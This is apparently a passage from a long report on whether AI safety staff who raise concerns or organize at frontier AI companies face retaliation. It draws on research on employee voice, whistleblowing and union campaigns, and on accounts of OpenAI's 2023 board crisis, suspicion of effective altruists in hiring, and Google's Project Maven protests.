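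Smith and his colleagues found one exception. Leaders didn't feel threatened by employees who challenged them but also helped them a great deal, for example by taking on some of a heavy workload. Shlegeris gives safety staff at a careless company similar but weaker advice, which is to demand almost no effort from other people. A researcher who spends a weekend fixing a product team's evaluation software may find it easier to object to the next launch. But helping a leader at an AI company often means helping the company go faster, which may be what the researcher objects to.

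A good personal relationship with a manager seems to help less than people expect. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study of employees who raised risks or objected to how things were done. The researchers expected employees who felt close to their leaders to raise such concerns more often, and leaders to be more receptive to them, but Hurst, one of the researchers, said "neither was true."

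The finding suggests that trust may do more to protect a researcher's access than to change a manager's mind. A manager can reject a warning from someone she trusts and still invite him to the next meeting. This complicates the case for having safety staff work through trust, but it doesn't show that trust is worthless.

Concerns about risk may be the hardest kind of message to deliver. MacMillan et al. (2020) distinguish promotive voice, which suggests improvements, from prohibitive voice, which tries to stop something harmful. They cite *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (2017) among the evidence that the difference matters for what happens after people speak. In the research that Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed, employees tended to feel proud after making suggestions. After raising concerns, they tended to feel anxious and drained and were less likely to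 speak up again. Nieberle and Fladerer advise employees who point out harm to suggest a practical improvement as well.

Most of what safety staff say is prohibitive. An evaluator who finds that a model can break into a computer network has bad news, and she may not have a fix. A letter asking a company not to build a certain kind of model is also prohibitive, though the signatories could soften it by proposing another design.

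However, Nieberle and Fladerer define voice as something an employee chooses to do, whereas evaluators are paid to report bad news. A manager who asked for a list of dangers has less reason to resent getting one. She may be more resentful if the evaluator then argues, without being asked, that the company should delay its launch. Research on voice therefore applies more to safety staff who go beyond their duties than to those who only carry them out.

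The manager's confidence also matters. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) tested whether managers who doubt their own ability avoid hearing from subordinates to protect their egos. In a field study, such managers asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, people made to feel less competent as managers gave harsher evaluations to an employee who spoke up and were less willing to use the employee's comments. If the same is true at AI companies, a reorganization that gives a safety team a less confident manager could reduce the team's influence even if nobody intended that.

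Timing might also matter. Nieberle and Fladerer wonder whether managers respond less well to people who speak up all the time than to those who rarely do. They cite one study in which employees who sometimes kept quiet on purpose got more credit for the ideas they did raise. This gives some support to people who advise patience, though the employees in that study were saving their arguments for a better moment rather than giving them up.

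### How silence spreads

Employees can stop speaking up without being punished. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that whole organizations can fall silent because managers fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralize decisions and provide few ways to report problems upward. Employees then talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The article is theoretical and contains no new data.

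Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 percent recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important problem with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would label them or think badly of them. Neel Nanda's worry that executives will see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" is similar, but it concerns a whole profession.

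Nieberle and Fladerer describe research on "voice contagion", in which employees who see a colleague speak up to a manager become more likely to do so themselves. Whether a staff letter encourages or silences colleagues probably depends a lot on what happens to the first people who sign. Several prominent Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon after he resigned, which looks more like contagion than a chilling effect. But Coxon had already left, so his colleagues hadn't seen how the company would treat someone who said the same things and stayed.

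### What happens to whistleblowers

Whistleblowers report illegal or improper conduct to someone inside or outside the organization who might stop it. Most requests by AI safety staff don't accuse anyone of breaking the law, so they usually threaten a company less than whistleblowing does. Studies of whistleblowers are still useful because they record what employers did to employees, whereas much of the research on employees who speak up in ordinary ways records what managers thought of them.

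In *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe studied American whistleblowers through interviews and questionnaires. Sixty-nine percent said they had lost their jobs or had to retire because of what they reported. Retaliation was most certain and severe when the misconduct was part of how the organization regularly made its money. Neither whistleblowers' personal characteristics nor how they disclosed the misconduct reliably protected them. If the pattern holds at AI companies, complaining about one careless engineer should be safer than complaining that the company releases models too early.

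In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee claimed that the company had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities as a result. Given these consequences, the researchers were surprised that employees came forward at all.

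Broader surveys usually find less retaliation. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' employment appeals, reported on surveys of federal employees from 1992 and 2010. In both years, about one third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. That share is large, but much lower than 69 or 82 percent.

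The findings differ partly because the studies covered different people. An employee whose manager quietly fixed the problem doesn't appear in a study of famous frauds and has little reason to contact a researcher looking for whistleblowers. Rothschild and Miethe's subjects and Dyck's named employees were mostly people whose dispute with their employer had already become serious. The federal survey also reached people whose reports had caused no trouble, though government workers have more job security than most employees of private companies.

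Survey estimates of retaliation against private-sector employees are unstable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit that runs the Global Business Ethics Survey, reported in 2021 that 79 percent of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. The actual rate of retaliation probably didn't nearly double in about three years. People may have started using the word "retaliation" more broadly, or the mix of people who reported misconduct may have changed. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the risk at an AI company.

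All these figures also rely mostly on the employees' own accounts. An employer would often give another explanation, as OpenAI did for its dismissals in October 2026, and outsiders usually can't tell who is right. Employees can also miss retaliation, because someone who never learns why a promotion went to a colleague can't report it as retaliation.

In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They concluded that a whistleblower's circumstances, such as how much support they have, might predict retaliation better than personal traits. They also warned that what people say they would do about wrongdoing differs from what they actually do. This is a reason to be careful with surveys on whether AI company employees would strike.

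Michael Rehg and colleagues surveyed employees of a large American military base for *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (2008). Whistleblowers who lacked support from others reported more retaliation, and women reported more than men. Those who reported more retaliation also tended to have worse relations with their supervisors and to take their complaints outside the organization. A company that punishes internal critics may therefore push them to criticize it publicly.

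### Speaking up with colleagues

Most research on voice is about one person talking to one manager. Nieberle and Fladerer's review excluded studies of team voice and counted only concerns raised inside the organization. Both criteria would exclude a petition signed by 30 researchers and published in a newspaper.

The closest thing to organized pressure in the review is amplification, in which a colleague publicly repeats someone's idea and credits them for it. Teammates thought better of amplified ideas, and the people who had them gained status, whether the ideas were warnings or suggestions. But the support came from one colleague at a time, and nobody was making a demand.

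For *Moves That Matter* (2001), Jane Dutton and colleagues collected 82 accounts of issue selling at a hospital. Issue selling means trying to get top managers to pay attention to a problem. The sellers considered how to present the issue, whom to involve and when to act, and they drew on their knowledge of the organization's goals and of who cared about what. Recruiting allies was an ordinary part of issue selling. A safety researcher who asks three respected engineers to support a proposal before it reaches an executive is selling an issue and also applying a mild form of organized pressure.

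Allies can also rescue an idea that managers have turned down. *The Voice Cultivation Process* (2021), by Patricia Satterstrom and colleagues, followed a health care team over time. Some suggestions that seemed to have failed were eventually adopted because other team members kept raising them, improved them or showed that they worked. A researcher who judges her influence by the first reply to each proposal may therefore underestimate it. Similarly, the proposal that Balesni and his colleagues made at OpenAI might still affect company policy, although all three of its best-known supporters have lost their jobs.

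*Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), by Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully, describes employees who are committed to their organization and also to a cause that conflicts with its dominant culture. Many safety staff resemble these "tempered radicals". People on both sides may think them hypocrites, and they are under constant pressure to conform or leave. Meyerson and Scully suggested that tempered radicals seek small wins, act on opportunities as they arise and keep close ties with people outside the organization who share their cause.

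Meyerson and Scully's "Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change" explains how someone can push for change inside an organization for years, but it doesn't measure how often such people succeed. It also recommends keeping ties to like-minded people outside the organization. That could cause trouble at an AI company, where ties to the safety community may keep a researcher's convictions alive but also make her managers suspicious. The radicals in the paper were often women or members of minorities in conventional companies, and their outside friends were unlikely to want to see confidential documents.

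### Union campaigns

Union campaigns provide the best numbers on how employers respond when workers act together openly. Kate Bronfenbrenner's *No Holds Barred* (2009) used a random sample of 1,004 American union elections held between 1999 and 2003, with detailed surveys on 562 of them. Employers fired workers in 34 percent of the campaigns, threatened to close all or part of the workplace in 57 percent, and threatened to cut wages or benefits in 47 percent. The surveys went to union organizers, who had reason to remember employers' worst conduct, although Bronfenbrenner also used government records of complaints against employers.

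*Unlawful* (2019) counted only legal complaints. This later study, by Celine McNicholas and colleagues at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, found that unions or workers had accused employers of breaking federal law in 41.5 percent of union elections in 2016 and 2017. About one election in five involved a charge that the employer had illegally fired someone. A charge isn't proof, but some fired workers never file one. Both studies also miss campaigns that collapsed before a vote, perhaps because the employer had already frightened workers.

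These percentages describe campaigns, so an individual worker's risk is much smaller. If a campaign has 25 active supporters and there is a one in five chance that the employer fires one of them, each supporter has on average a 0.8 percent chance of losing the job. But an employer who wants to stop a campaign will usually fire an organizer. If the person fired were always one of the campaign's two leaders, each leader would have a 10 percent chance of losing the job and the other supporters would have none.

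Alexander expects AI companies to be more restrained, because their researchers are hard to replace. But a company could weaken a group of researchers without firing anyone, by giving them less information, and neither study recorded whether employers did this. Warehouse and hospital workers can often do their jobs without knowing their employer's plans, but an alignment researcher is much less useful if she can't see the next model.

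### When employees have a formal say

German law gives employees a voice that managers can't easily withdraw. Employees can elect a works council. Managers must inform and consult the council, and they need its agreement for some decisions, such as those about working hours. In larger companies, employees also elect some members of the supervisory board. Because the law requires managers to deal with these representatives, managers can infer less about an employee's loyalty from taking part than from joining a protest.

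*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, used a change in German law to estimate the effects of giving workers board seats. From August 1994, newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to give workers a third of the seats, while existing ones still did. The study found no sign that worker directors reduced investment. Companies that had them used more capital and paid about the same wages.

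Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that employee board seats and works councils had zero or slightly positive effects. One likely reason is that employee representatives seldom have enough power to get their way, since owners and managers keep the final say on most important questions.

Both sides of the dispute about organizing can use these results. Formal representation doesn't seem to cause the damage expected from a backlash, since companies with worker directors go on investing, but it doesn't give workers much control either. The studies measured wages, investment and productivity, so they don't show whether directors began settling sensitive questions before meeting with the worker representatives. Directors at an AI company might do that if its safety staff had a seat on the board.

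### Comparing internal and public pressure

Employees who report wrongdoing outside their organization seem to face more retaliation, but also to bring about more change. *Internal vs. External Whistleblowers* (1998), by Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus, examined 33 cases of whistleblowers who had been wrongfully fired. Those who had gone to outsiders suffered more extensive retaliation than those who had reported only internally, but they also had better evidence and were more successful in changing what the organization did. Because all 33 had been fired, the study can't show how likely dismissal is after either kind of report.

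It's also unclear how much of the extra retaliation comes from going public. Rehg's study suggests that some people go outside because their employers have already punished them. They would appear in a comparison as external whistleblowers who suffered badly, although much of the harm came before they went outside. External whistleblowers might also have been more successful because they had better evidence, which would have helped them through any channel.

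Nieberle and Fladerer cite work by Isaakyan and colleagues (2021) showing that managers were more willing to back the same kind of suggestion when an employee made it in private, where it didn't threaten their image, than in front of others. This supports Nanda's preference for internal persuasion over public statements, although he also recommends posting alarming examples in popular internal channels, which would have an audience.

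Together these studies make it likely that an employee who criticizes the company publicly will lose more goodwill than one who makes the same point privately. Private criticism can also hurt an employee, since Burris's challengers got worse ratings for criticism that never left the organization. The studies don't show that the goodwill lost by going public outweighs what publicity might gain.

### Comparing individual and collective pressure

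None of the studies described here compares one employee making a demand with a group making the same demand, so they can't directly show whether organizing makes a backlash more likely. Union campaigns differ from individual complaints in what workers ask for, who asks and how much money is at stake. The evidence on amplification and issue selling suggests that allies make a proposal stronger, but the allies in those studies weren't threatening to leave or tell the press.

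Managers could react to a group of critics in two opposite ways. In Smith and Kirkman's study, leaders withheld power from employees they found threatening, and 20 critics are presumably more threatening than one. But a manager can dismiss one critic as eccentric or bitter more easily than 20 of her best people.

Even less is known about colleagues who don't speak up. The research on co-workers that Nieberle and Fladerer collected examines what co-workers feel, think and do after someone speaks up, not whether the manager then trusts them less. They also found very few studies that followed people over time, and those looked only at how the people who spoke up felt. So if managers take years to forgive a whole safety team for a letter that five of its members signed, this research wouldn't have detected it.

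None of the studies looked at an AI company. Many of their subjects worked in restaurants, hospitals or government, where employees rarely know secrets worth billions of dollars and employers can usually replace them. AI executives have more secrets to protect, so they should be quicker to restrict information than the managers in these studies. They should also be slower to fire people, because researchers are scarce. Both differences would make a backlash more likely to take the form of sidelining employees instead of firing them.

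An experiment could test part of this fairly cheaply. Researchers could give technology managers the same safety concern, varying only whether one employee or ten had raised it and whether they used a memo or an open letter. The managers would then choose whom to invite to a confidential launch meeting. If the candidates included a teammate who hadn't signed anything, the results would show whether managers hold the letter against her. The candidates would still be imaginary, as they were for Burris's participants, and the experiment couldn't show how long a real executive's distrust would last.

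## Suspicion of effective altruists at AI companies and its effect on hiring

Screening job candidates by affiliation would start with managers who distrust effective altruists. Distrust of the movement grew sharply in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and several commentators blamed the directors' links to it. Employees who later organized for safety therefore did so in an industry already suspicious of people like them. It is much less clear whether anyone has lost or been denied a job because of that suspicion.

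### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023). The announcement gave no example, and the directors said very little in public for months afterward, so other people supplied the explanation.

Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three of OpenAI's six directors as having deep ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at several organizations linked to the movement, including Open Philanthropy, the funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's most important institutions. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, had a looser tie. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and was a director of Moskovitz's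 software company. A fourth director, Ilya Sutskever, held views on AI that were sympathetic to the movement. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

Toner's and McCauley's close connections show whom the directors knew and what they cared about, but not why the board acted. Other reports made the theory more plausible. According to a second report in Fortune (2023), anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed over how fast to sell the technology.

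Some people in the industry were quick to blame the movement. The investor Vinod Khosla wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, raged at the possibility of an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", though he prefaced the charge with "if" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down). Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted him and conceded that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, but thought the episode would make it less popular. Within four days, even Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the movement's large donors, told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" were, accepting that the movement's ideas had motivated the arrangement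 that had just failed.

### The letter that helped to restore him

By the end of Monday, before the directors had explained themselves, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors who were holding out resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories told the board that it "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Silicon Republic). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), but even if a few dozen did not, nearly the whole company had signed.

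Sutskever signed too, although he had voted as a director to fire Altman. Altman returned within days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo kept his seat, so the company did not remove everyone Semafor had listed.

The OpenAI staff letter calling for the ousted chief executive's return succeeded more completely than any other organized pressure at a frontier AI company, and it succeeded against the people whom the press identified with the safety community. The conditions were unusually favorable. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave. They also expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company holding together. Business Insider later reported that long-serving employees had phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign, and that many signatories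 did not want to work at Microsoft. Investors and the ousted chief executive wanted the same outcome as the staff.

A safety campaign would usually lack nearly all of these advantages. Meeting its demands may lower the value of employees' shares, and the campaign has to persuade the chief executive.

The letter is also evidence against the idea that safety staff had backed a coup. Since 97 percent of employees signed it, most of the safety staff must have signed. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, said publicly that the board should resign. A manager who suspected safety researchers as a group after the crisis was therefore suspecting many people who had sided with Altman.

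### What the directors and two books said later

Toner gave her fullest account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She had also co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, and she said Altman reacted by lying to other directors to push her off the board.

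Sutskever's account came out in October 2025, when a court released his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written the other directors a 52-page memo alleging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and turned executives against one another. He also testified that, the day after the firing, the directors had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The talks came to nothing, but to anyone who believed that the safety community had been trying to take over the company, they were the most damaging detail to emerge.

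Both were defending a decision that had gone badly for them. But people on the other side also denied that the board had fired Altman for going too fast. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend, said it hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

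The directors did care about safety, and they accused Altman of misrepresenting some safety work. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a late 2022 meeting at which he told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also traces much of the evidence against Altman to Sutskever and to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati had no particular link to effective altruism, and she signed the letter to bring him back.

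In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes a longer conflict between "Boomers", who wanted to build and release AI quickly, and "Doomers", who feared catastrophe. She is skeptical of both camps, since each believed that it should be the one to develop the technology. Her book gives some support to the view that ideology mattered at OpenAI, because the two camps had distrusted each other for years. It gives much less support to the idea that the movement planned Altman's firing, because the complaints that set it off came from senior executives who worked with him every day.

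The simpler story had circulated for six months to two years before these accounts appeared. A manager at another company who remembers only the November 2023 headlines would reasonably believe that two or three effective altruists had nearly destroyed OpenAI.

### Whether the suspicion came from the crisis

Altman was critical of effective altruism before his board fired him. In November 2022, days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, he called it an "incredibly flawed movement" on Twitter. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had been the movement's best-known donor. The collapse damaged the movement's reputation widely, so some of the distrust that people now trace to OpenAI's board would have existed anyway.

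There is some named testimony that the crisis made things worse for safety staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, it asked him whether the Superalignment team was loyal to the company and what he had done during the board crisis. If he remembers correctly, the company was suspicious of his whole team five months after most of its members had presumably signed the letter. Other former employees, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, have said that people focused on AGI safety lost standing, but they have usually described a conflict between safety and commerce, and haven't said that managers asked who was an effective altruist.

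Altman's own later explanation is also about outlook. Asked in a New Yorker profile published in April 2026 why so many safety researchers had left, he said his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. An employee could take that as a sign that he was in the wrong company, but Altman wasn't admitting that anyone had kept the employee out of a meeting.

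Members of the movement noticed that people had begun to treat them differently. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 that they had seen a lot of animosity from OpenAI and prominent venture capital firms, and expected effective altruists to feel uncomfortable applying to such places. They blamed FTX most, then the board crisis, then some of the movement's work on AI policy. They also complained that when the policy people upset someone, everybody in the movement got the blame. The case against organizing predicts that blame will spread the same way inside companies.

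Others in the movement thought people were hiding their ties to it too much. Pham (2024), in *On Owning Our EA Affiliation*, argued that openness was better for the world and for people's careers. Her example was an organization whose leaders had never concealed their affiliation, and whose outside contacts easily distinguished it from Sam Bankman-Fried and Sam Altman. One organization that outlasted the scandals can't show how others fared. But she had a point that when someone discovers a link a colleague has played down, it looks more important than it was.

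### Anthropic's leaders and the movement

Anthropic's founders had more ties to effective altruism than most. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites Time's finding that effective altruists were prominent among the company's early staff and funders, though neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as one. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes Dario as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, remains one of the movement's leading advocates and works at Anthropic.

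Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". An anonymous member of the movement responded with a forum post called *Anthropic Is Not Being Consistently Candid About Their Connection to EA*, whose title poked fun at both OpenAI's old board and Anthropic. The post listed Anthropic's ties to the movement, including Dario Amodei's early pledge to give part of his income through Giving What We Can, a charity that two of the movement's founders set up.

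A person can share most of effective altruism's beliefs and still dislike the name, and many people who worry about AI have never belonged to the movement. But the leaders of the company that employs some of its best-known members evidently saw a benefit in distancing themselves from it. If a chief executive sees that benefit, job applicants may well see it too.

### Political attacks on "doomers"

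Keeping their distance didn't protect them from criticism. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to win rules that would burden its smaller rivals. He has also called organizations linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The attacks became much more frequent in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called the ideology "dangerous". A White House memo accused the movement of caring more about shrimp than about families, a reference to its work on animal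 welfare. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism", although Amodei doesn't call himself an effective altruist.

Two of the attacks targeted employees. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military, blamed the movement for the alarm over AI and said its followers wanted to take control of the technology away from ordinary Americans. He began with Coxon's resignation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, Wang (2026) presented the calls for a slowdown as a premeditated effort by a network of charities, research groups and political committees.

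People in the safety community openly know one another, share funders and coordinate. But more than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", including OpenAI's chief scientist, and the two largest companies endorsed it. A network that controlled all these signatories and companies would have little need for a letter. Wang's article is better evidence of how hostile readers interpret staff letters than of how this letter came about. Neither Wang nor Sankar manages safety staff at a frontier company.

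The campaign could still influence those who do. An executive who hopes for Pentagon contracts has a reason to keep effective altruists out of view even if none of her employees has ever signed anything. In the break-even formula, this raises p0, the chance of losing managers' trust anyway. Companies also face pressure in the other direction. Forlini notes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A company that got rid of its most worried employees while the public is this worried would have to explain why to its customers.

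### Evidence of screening

No written policy, leaked instruction to recruiters, court filing, or on-the-record statement by a recruiter has come to light showing that a frontier AI company rejected applicants for their ties to effective altruism.

Such evidence has surfaced in another industry. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, raided a small firm, the Consulting Association, and found files on 3,213 construction workers. More than 40 building companies had used them to vet applicants. Many entries recorded union activity, and some recorded complaints about safety on building sites. Workers had suspected a blacklist for years, but most people could not confirm it until the regulator seized the files. The lack of a document at AI companies is therefore evidence against a formal, shared system, which would need records. It is weaker evidence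 against a hiring manager rejecting an applicant after reading their forum posts.

Few people have spoken under their own names about the effect on hiring. In the discussion of her post, Pham acknowledged that her public association with the movement was part of the reason she hadn't received a particular job offer. She added that there was more to the story, and that she wouldn't have traded her openness for the job. She was a full-time community organizer for EA Switzerland, so her experience is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google chooses engineers.

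The anonymous forum member who described animosity from OpenAI had also heard of several people whom employers had turned down for AI policy jobs because of their history in the movement. Another participant asked how those people knew the reason. An employer might have told them, or they might have inferred it from gossip. Policy jobs also differ from research jobs, because a think tank or congressional office may worry about how an applicant's ties will look to politicians. Such employers would have had more reason to worry since September 2026.

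The rest of the evidence is rumor or prediction. The commenters who expected companies to filter out people "tagged" as wanting a slowdown were guessing. A technology founder said in a 2024 interview that he thought AI companies were "cleaning up house", but he did not elaborate.

Even a company's own hiring figures might not show whether suspicion of effective altruists affects its hiring. If 200 people with visible ties to the safety community apply for engineering jobs in a year, and the company normally hires 2 percent of applicants, it should hire about four of them. If it hires two, screening may have halved their chances, but a company that ignored those ties would also hire two or fewer by chance in nearly one year in four. Outsiders would find it even harder to tell, because they don't know how many such people applied.

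### Evidence that companies kept hiring from the safety community

Anthropic doesn't exclude effective altruists. Besides Karnofsky, it hired Joe Carlsmith from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI is a better place to test whether suspicion affects hiring, because the suspicion should be strongest there.

OpenAI kept hiring from safety organizations after the board crisis. When Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni published their 2025 paper on keeping models' reasoning readable, Korbak worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. OpenAI later hired them both. In early 2026 it also hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparedness work. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, Jasmine Wang, another of the safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that the company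 had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. OpenAI probably would not have had a safety researcher help with hiring if it were determined to keep the safety community out.

In the summer of 2026, the *Opportunities Board* on the movement's own website still listed a job in alignment research at OpenAI as a way to have direct impact on an important cause. The listing shows that someone thought the job was worth applying for, but not that OpenAI hired anyone through it.

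These hires are strong evidence against a ban but only weak evidence against a milder reluctance to hire, because OpenAI needs people who can test models for deception and many of them have worked at places like Apollo. Korbak and Balesni also stayed only until October 2026. If the company did dismiss them for being too close to outside organizations, which it denies, then suspicion affected them after they were hired. A company that can dismiss people later doesn't need to screen them out when hiring, though hiring and then dismissing them would be expensive.

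If fewer safety-minded people applied to OpenAI, the reason could also be something other than rejection by the company. In 2024 some effective altruists wanted the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours to stop advertising OpenAI's jobs, and Holly Elmore tells people not to work at any frontier company. Anthropic competes for the same candidates. People have also left DeepMind for other organizations, including Josh Engels, who worked on AGI safety there and moved to METR in August 2026. Staff who organize may reduce applications further if their complaints persuade like-minded people to stay away.

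### Experiments with matched applications

Economists and political scientists have a good way to detect preferences that employers won't admit to. They answer job advertisements with invented applications that differ in only one detail, then count the replies. Because the detail is assigned to employers at random, a difference in replies must come from the detail, or from luck if the numbers are small.

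For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (2015), Karen Gift and Thomas Gift emailed 1,200 résumés to employers in two American counties, one very liberal and one very conservative. Some of the résumés mentioned work for a political party. Applicants whose party was in the local minority were significantly less likely to get a reply than applicants who mentioned no party. Applicants from the majority party did no better than those who mentioned none.

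The effect can be much larger when people choose directly between two candidates. In Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood's experiment in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Americans awarded a scholarship to one of two high school students. Roughly four in five party supporters picked the student from their own party. Participants didn't have to work with the student or face consequences for choosing badly, so the result probably overstates how much a careful employer would favor their own side.

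The evidence on whether employers avoid hiring union supporters is mixed. *Hiring Discrimination Against Pro-union Applicants* (Stijn Baert and Eddy Omey, 2015) found that Belgian employers gave fewer positive replies to test applications that revealed support for a union. *Blacklist or Short List* (A. Nicole Kreisberg and Nathan Wilmers, 2022) described a similar test in the United States and found little sign overall that employers held union support against applicants. This is surprising given how hard many American employers fight unions once a campaign begins. Perhaps the people who sort applications don't think about unions until there is one to fight, or don't assume from one line on a résumé that the applicant will start a campaign.

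Small penalties are easy to miss in any of these studies. With 400 applications of each kind and a usual reply rate of 15 percent, a gap of less than about 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If employers turned away a tenth of the union supporters they would otherwise have called back, the rate would fall to 13.5 percent, a drop far too small for an experiment of that size to detect.

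If effective altruism works like a party label, Gift and Gift's results suggest that it would hurt applicants where most people dislike it without helping them much elsewhere. The label does give some indication of a person's politics. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70 percent of the movement's members leaned left, which would be unremarkable in San Francisco but might stand out at a defense contractor. The Belgian results suggest that some employers mark down applicants for signs that they may side with organized workers, even in a country where unions are an ordinary part of working life.

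The comparison fails in two ways. These experiments covered ordinary jobs, for which an employer may sort through many applications from strangers in an afternoon. A frontier company often hears about a researcher from a colleague, reads his papers and interviews him for hours, so it has better information and less need to rely on a label. It also has few comparable candidates if it rejects him.

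A party volunteer can also leave the party off his résumé, but a researcher who spent three years at METR can't leave out METR, because the job that reveals his ties is also the best evidence of his skill. A safety team that rejected such people would lose many of the best candidates. If an engineer who ran an effective altruism group in college applies to work on the chatbot, though, the company can hire someone else, and nobody will ask why. A company would therefore lose the least by screening applicants for jobs outside the safety team. Almost all the hires that outsiders can see, such as Korbak and Balesni, are on the safety team.

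## Google's response to staff organizing since 2018

Google has dealt with organized staff for longer than any other company that now trains frontier models. In 2018 its employees won several concessions, and Google isn't known to have fired anyone for protesting that year. From 2019 it shared less information with staff, and it later dismissed dozens of protesters and returned to military work. Managers' resentment of the early protests probably contributed to these changes, but Google also grew, changed executives and faced new competitors in those years. There is much less evidence that Google turned against safety researchers who had not joined the protests.

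### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Employees who learned in early 2018 that Google was working on it wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed the letter when The New York Times published it in April. The total later passed 4,000, nearly 5 percent of the workforce, and about a dozen employees resigned.

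On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that broke international norms. In October Google stopped bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying that the work might not fit the principles and that the company lacked some of the required certifications.

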